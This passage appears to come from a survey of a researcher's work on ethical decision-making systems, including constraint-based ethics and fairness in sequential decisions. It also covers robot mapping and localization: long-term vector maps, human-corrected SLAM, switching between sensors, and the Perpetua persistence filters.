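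This result supports the researchers' view that human error in design is a major ethical risk. Computer scientists understand the errors of approximate algorithms fairly well, but designers follow no standard when they leave something out of a model, and they rarely tell the user. One of the researchers' examples is a meal planner that optimizes nutrition but ignores allergies, religion and cost, so it produces a plan that is optimal within the model but useless to the user.

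They recommend meeting the people affected, with help from social scientists, to learn what matters to them, and don't think online surveys can replace these meetings. They also call for standards for particular kinds of systems and a catalogue of the variables that designers commonly omit. Finally, they call for complete prototypes, because many bad assumptions become apparent only in a working system.

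### The 2021 workshop and the fairness paper

In October 2021, Nashed and Svegliato co-chaired ERS 2021, an online workshop on ethical robotic systems at the robotics conference IROS. They invited philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers as well as engineers. One speaker, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, had co-authored the only earlier system they knew of that applied explicit rules to whole sequences of actions. Nashed and Svegliato had criticised that system for weighing norms against the task, because it then can't guarantee that the norms will be followed. The organizers also included Louise Dennis, who later co-authored the paper about Hal's insulin. IROS accepted the workshop again in 2024.

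Nashed and Svegliato worked with Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research on *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which compares machine ethics with research on algorithmic fairness. Fairness researchers mostly study systems that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and ask whether errors fall equally on different groups. Machine ethics researchers study systems that act repeatedly, and ask whether those systems follow rules. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett argue that each field has methods the other needs, but that few transfer without changes.

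Their main example is a power plant that can raise prices or cut off neighbourhoods when demand is too high. The plant's model may correctly represent one neighbourhood as more prone to shortages. If that is because its infrastructure was neglected for years, and the neglect follows racial lines, an optimal policy can repeat the injustice without breaking any rule. A fairness audit could detect the pattern in who loses power, but a fairness constraint would be harder to write. The model usually has no variable for race, and adding one changes nothing unless it affects the rewards or transitions.

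The authors again argue against changing a system's behaviour by adjusting its reward, which they call the most popular method and the least effective. Constraints are the only method they know that can guarantee behaviour in individual cases, and writing them makes moral assumptions explicit. But choosing good constraints is about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness, and constraints are complex, so developers seldom use them.

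Nashed and colleagues also wrote in the paper that they knew of no ethical decision-making system in real operation, and that researchers are "almost completely in the dark" about effects outside the model. Full evaluation requires deployment, which is expensive and can be unsafe. An outside auditor of a self-driving car would need the car and all its software. The same uncertainty applies to ECAS, since both 2021 papers relied on simulations.

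Their recommendations concern the design process more than the algorithms. They want researchers to study how developers choose states and rewards, record the reasons, and produce checklists for predicting whom a change to the model will affect. They also call for developers to involve the full range of stakeholders, and for fairness-style audits, better explanations and more human involvement in decisions with ethical consequences.

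The first ECAS papers also assumed that the system can always observe its exact state, but a car's sensors can't detect whether a child is standing behind a parked van. In *Selected Publications*, Nashed lists a 2024 paper led by Qingyuan Lu that extends ECAS to partial observability, where a system has to act on probabilities about its present state. Strict rules are especially awkward in this setting. If there is always some chance that a child is behind the van, a rule that allows no risk of hitting one would keep the car from ever driving past.

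## Robot maps that fail or go out of date: the thesis and the Montreal research

A robot that navigates with sensors never observes its exact position, so it has to estimate it, usually by comparing what it senses with a map. The estimate can go wrong because the building has changed, the map is distorted, or the sensors can't pick out enough of the surroundings. Nashed has worked on these problems since 2016, longer than on any other subject in robotics.

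### Keeping only what lasts

In an office, walls stay put for years, chairs move every few days and people move all the time. A robot in a large building may not revisit every room often enough to keep a map of everything current. In *Curating Long-Term Vector Maps*, Nashed and Biswas (2016) instead mapped only the walls and other permanent features, much like an architect's floor plan.

The robot collects laser readings on each visit, and the software processes them afterwards. It divides the floor into a fine grid and gives each cell a weight that measures the evidence for a surface there. Someone who walks through the laser beam leaves few readings in any one cell. The software therefore changes each weight to 0 if it is no more than a fifth of the maximum, and to 1 otherwise. It then averages the weights over all visits and discards readings from places where the average is 0.95 or less.

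If all visits count equally, a chair that stands in the same spot on four visits out of five averages 0.8, so the map omits it. In laser scans, a closed door looks like part of the wall, but if it is open on one visit out of 20, the average is exactly 0.95 and the software leaves a gap for the doorway. Some doors in the tests were open only once. After a single visit, the method can't distinguish a chair from a wall.

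The software then fits straight lines to the remaining readings. It estimates how accurately it has placed the ends of a line by adding simulated sensor noise and refitting the line many times. When a later visit produces a matching line, it merges the two using a short numerical summary of each line's past readings, so it never has to store the readings themselves, which may number in the millions.

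Nashed and Biswas tested the method in four indoor environments over 38 visits. The maps showed all 7 doorways and none of the 73 movable objects. In the two environments where they checked distances between features, the average error was about 2 cm. The maps had around 30 lines each, compared with over 3,000 features from a standard method of tracing outlines, and took up only a few kilobytes. The method needs laser scans that other software has already aligned, and it can't repair a map on which the robot misjudged its position.

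### Letting a person correct the map

People can often spot such an error at once, for example when a straight corridor looks bent on the map. Nashed and Biswas (2018) made use of this in *Human-in-the-Loop SLAM*. The user draws a line along each of two walls on a screen and specifies whether they are the same stretch of wall, lie on one straight line, are parallel, or are perpendicular.

Users draw imprecisely, so the program first works out which laser readings they meant. It selects the readings near the drawn line, moves the line to fit them, and repeats both steps from the new position until the line stops moving.

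The program then corrects the robot's path, which it represents as a series of poses. A pose is the robot's position and heading at one moment. The program shifts the poses from which the robot saw the second wall, and all later ones, to where the correction requires. This leaves a jump in the path, which the program spreads over the poses in between. Finally, it adjusts the whole path to minimize a total cost:

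$$X^{*}=\arg\min_{X}\Big[\sum_i c_r(r_i)+\sum_j c_m(h_j)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the list of poses, the $r_i$ are constraints from the robot's own sensors, and the $h_j$ are the user's corrections. Each penalty $c$ rises as the path departs from the constraint. Earlier corrections stay in the sum, so a new one can't simply override them.

If the user marks two walls as lying on one straight line, the penalty rises with the angle and the sideways gap between them, but not with their distance along the line. This is useful because it is often easier to see that two pieces of wall line up than that they are the same piece.

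Nashed and Biswas compared four maps with measurements made by hand. The corrections reduced the average error in angles from 6.74° to 1.4°, and in distances from 2.71 m to 0.04 m. The largest map covered almost a kilometre of travel through three buildings and needed 16 corrections. Several smaller maps took under 15 minutes each, including one where a sensor failure had caused an error of about 30 degrees in the robot's heading.

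The starting maps were poor partly because the software that made them looked for loop closures only within short stretches of the route. Nashed and Biswas did not compare their method with automatic loop closure over the whole route, so it is unclear how much a person would add to a good automatic system.

### Why one SLAM system is not enough

Human help is also hard to scale, as Nashed acknowledged in his thesis, *Multi-SLAM Systems for Fault-Tolerant Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*. The thesis is dated February 2024, although his CV gives 2023 for the degree. It brings together his earlier mapping papers and proposes a robot that switches between SLAM systems by itself. One of those papers, the lane-identification study from Nissan, uses lane markings and nearby vehicles and allows for errors in the map's road layout.

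The SLAM system in the 2021 paper from his time at Amazon is specialized for cheap home robots with depth sensors. It matches whole walls and other flat surfaces instead of thousands of separate points. Matching took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 22 for a standard point-based method. In a long, straight corridor, the system can use the walls to work out how far the robot is from each side, but not how far along it has gone. It has to detect the missing direction and rely on its motion sensors for that direction.

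Stereo cameras have different weaknesses, such as mirrors, moving pictures on screens and very low light. Nashed observed that the two kinds of system often fail in different situations, so a robot with both could switch to whichever still works. He compared this to a professor carrying a large dog downstairs, who looks at the steps when the light is on and feels for them with his feet when it is off.

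SLAM systems produce up to 20 or 30 position estimates a second, and Nashed put the accuracy they need at well above 99.99%. At 25 estimates a second, one bad estimate in 10,000 would mean a failure about every seven minutes.

He hypothesized that choosing from a portfolio of existing algorithms during operation is a realistic alternative to building one universal system. In a SLAM system, the front end extracts features from the sensor data, and the back end uses them to calculate the robot's path. Most of the computation happens in the back end, which works in much the same way whatever the sensor. A robot can therefore run several front ends at once without too much extra computation and pass the most promising features to a single back end.

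To choose well, the robot has to judge how accurate each system currently is, but it can't check this directly because it doesn't know its true position. Nashed trained neural networks to predict the error. He used KITTI, a public collection of recorded car journeys with accurate positions, and two open-source systems: ORB-SLAM2, which uses stereo cameras, and CAE-LO, which uses a laser scanner.

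The networks had to assign each error to one of five size ranges, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For errors in position, they were right 57% to 62% of the time with the camera system and 42% to 55% with the laser system. For errors in heading, the figures were about 70% and 61%. The training penalized underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because a robot that overestimates its error can take another measurement, while one that underestimates it may act on a wrong position.

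### When to switch

Even with good predictions, the robot shouldn't always use the sensor that looks best at the moment. In *Choosing the Right Tool for the Job*, Nashed, Grupen and Zilberstein (2024) pointed out that camera features can't be matched with laser features, so a robot that switches sensors loses the recent data that made its estimates stable. Their simulation divides the error by the square root of the number of consecutive steps with the same sensor, counting at most five.

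Suppose the robot has used its laser for at least five steps when conditions get worse, so that a single laser reading would be off by 0.8 m and a camera reading by 0.5 m. If it stays with the laser, the error is 0.36 m at each step. If it switches, the error is 0.50 m at first, then 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25. Switching to the camera lowers the total error only if the bad conditions last at least four steps.

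Nashed and colleagues modelled this choice as a partially observable MDP because the robot can't be certain how good each sensor's data is. The robot has a laser scanner, a camera and a Kinect depth sensor. A state combines the quality of each sensor's data (three levels each), the quality of the last solution (five levels) and the sensor in use, which makes 27 × 5 × 3 = 405 states. At every step, a classifier rates the data from each sensor and is right about 80% of the time. The policy uses these ratings to update the probability of each state, then selects a sensor, taking future errors into account.

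They ran 90 simulated trials on maps that mixed up to ten kinds of surroundings, such as a dim old building and an open lawn. The average errors were:

| How the robot chose its sensor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Policy from the partially observable MDP | 0.27 m |
| Highest-rated sensor at each step | 0.41 m |
| One sensor for the whole trip, chosen from the map in advance | 0.44 m |
| At random | 0.93 m |

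Following the ratings at every step was hardly better than keeping one sensor throughout, so most of the gain came from planning ahead. The policy made 81% of its switches only after the current sensor had been rated lower more than twice in a row. With a broken sensor, the policy's average error was 0.32 m, even without being adapted to the failure. The best alternative averaged 0.39 m, although it chose only among the working sensors.

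The simulation favours the policy somewhat, because it penalizes switching in the way the policy's own model predicts. It also leaves out loop closure and the build-up of errors over time. The simulated classifier's assumed accuracy of 80% is higher than the thesis networks achieved on real data, though it has three categories to choose from and they had five. The thesis offers some support from existing software, as Nashed found that choosing between ORB-SLAM2 and CAE-LO improved accuracy significantly.

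### Perpetua: predicting what will still be there

The vector maps of 2016 leave out everything that moves. A robot can work out where it is without that information, but it needs to know about movable things to fetch a mug or find a free parking space. Perpetua, a method Nashed developed in Montreal with lead author Miguel Saavedra-Ruiz and two others, predicts when such things will appear and disappear.

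Perpetua extends the persistence filter, which David Rosen and two colleagues introduced in 2016. The filter estimates the probability that something the robot saw earlier is still there. It assumes that an object stays for an unknown length of time and then disappears, and it allows for sensors that miss an object that is present or report one that is absent.

Suppose the probability that a mug is on a table is 0.8. The robot misses a mug that is there 10% of the time, and reports one that isn't there 5% of the time. It looks and sees no mug. Either the mug is there and the robot missed it, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or the mug has gone and the robot is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The new probability that it is there is

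$$\frac{0.08}{0.08+0.19}\approx 0.30$$

If the robot looked again immediately and still didn't see the mug, the probability that the mug was there would fall to about 0.04. If the robot had seen the mug the first time, the probability would have risen to 0.99. Between looks, the probability falls gradually because the mug is more likely to have gone as time passes.

The original persistence filter treats every disappearance as permanent. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues added an emergence filter, which models an object that is absent for an unknown time and then returns. Perpetua starts with the persistence filter, switches to the emergence filter when the probability of presence drops below 0.05, and switches back when it rises above 0.95. In the mug example, the second failure would trigger a switch. Perpetua predicts the future by running the filters forward and switching at the same thresholds.

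A single typical length of stay is often too simple a model, since a car may park for ten minutes or for a whole working day. Perpetua uses a mixture of several filters, each with its own pattern of stays or absences. It relies on the filter that best fits the observations so far, because averaging them could produce a prediction that fits neither kind of stay. After each switch, the new filters start mostly from what Perpetua learned when it last used them, with a 10% share for the original settings so that it can still adapt to a change of habits.

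The original filter also needs someone to specify how long objects tend to stay. Perpetua learns this from past observations, even noisy ones. It first splits the record wherever the object seems to have come or gone. It then estimates how long each stay lasted and which pattern it belongs to, adjusts the patterns to match, and repeats these two steps. In the simplest version, a pattern's average stay is the mean of its stays, so stays of 10, 20 and 30 minutes give an average of 20. A standard statistical criterion that penalizes complexity sets the number of patterns, up to a maximum of five.

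### How well Perpetua predicts

The first test was a simulated room with eight landmarks, four of which disappeared and returned after 1 to 20 minutes. A robot observed the room for 12 hours to learn the patterns and for another 3 hours as a test. 10% of its observations were wrong. The second test used over 12,000 photographs of a Brazilian university's parking lot, taken every five minutes for more than 30 days from two floors of a building. One view covered 28 spaces and the other 45. An off-the-shelf object detector classified each space as occupied or empty, with 85.5% accuracy for the first view and 79.9% for the second.

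The researchers compared Perpetua with four other methods. FreMEn looks for repeating cycles, and ARMA is a standard statistical model for time series. The other two were the persistence filter and PF LSTE, a variant that gives more weight to the latest observation. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave both filters mixtures and learned settings too.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a method's success rates when the object is present and when it is absent. Guessing would score 0.5. Each figure is the method's best result across the prediction times tested.

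| Method | Simulated room | Parking, 28 spaces | Parking, 45 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreMEn | 0.534 | 0.592 | 0.602 |
| ARMA | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.636 |
| Persistence filter | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| PF LSTE | 0.614 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| Perpetua (exponential) | 0.737 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| Perpetua (log-normal) | 0.738 | 0.811 | 0.777 |

The two versions of Perpetua differ in the mathematical form they assume for how long a landmark stays. In the simulated room, both scored far higher than the other methods and did as well as versions given the true settings. A score of 0.74 may be close to the maximum there, because half the landmarks never disappeared. If each of those can score only 0.5, a perfect method would average 0.75.

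In the parking lot, Perpetua led PF LSTE by only about one percentage point, and the log-normal version was slightly behind. PF LSTE also had a smaller average error in its probabilities for the 45 spaces, 0.285 compared with 0.359. FreMEn and ARMA did better than Perpetua for predictions more than ten hours ahead in that view. Perpetua's advantage was clearer when observations were scarce. With only 10% of the test observations, its exponential version beat the other methods in the parking lot.

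### The 2026 successor

In *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026), Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues identified two limits in Perpetua. First, its switching depends on fixed thresholds and needs computationally demanding simulation to detect changes. Second, if the robot goes a long time without observations, Perpetua can predict only a regular alternation between presence and absence, which may drift from what really happens. Paull is also an author of this paper, but Nashed is not.

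Their new version, Perpetua\*, runs the persistence and emergence models all the time and weights their predictions:

$$p(M\mid Y)\;\propto\; p(Y\mid M)^{\alpha(t)}\,p_t(M)$$

Here $M$ is one of the two models and $Y$ is the observations so far. The term $p(Y\mid M)$ measures how well the model explains them, and $p_t(M)$ is the prior probability that the model applies at time $t$. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1 at the latest observation and shrinks towards 0 as time passes without another, so old evidence gradually counts for less relative to the prior.

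Suppose the observations favour the persistence model by 9 to 1, but the prior for that time of night favours the emergence model by 4 to 1. Just after the last observation, the persistence model gets 69% of the weight. It gets 43% when $\alpha$ has fallen to 0.5, and close to 20% after a very long gap. The prior can come from FreMEn, which did well on distant predictions in the parking lot, or from a large language model if there are no data about the place. Predictions that use the language model's prior depend on how typical the place is.

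The researchers built Perpetua\* into a map called PredictiveGraphs, which links each movable object to the places where the robot has seen it. A mug might have links to a cupboard, a countertop and a sink, each with its own changing probability. If someone asks where the mug will be this evening, the system returns the most probable place, or reports the mug as absent if no probability is high enough. It calculates the probabilities separately, so it can place one mug in two locations at once, which is sometimes useful because a robot may not be able to tell several white mugs apart.

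They tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory they observed over three weeks. It predicted future states better than the methods they compared it with, even when the patterns changed. Someone still has to mark the possible locations in advance, so the system can't predict that a mug will turn up anywhere else.
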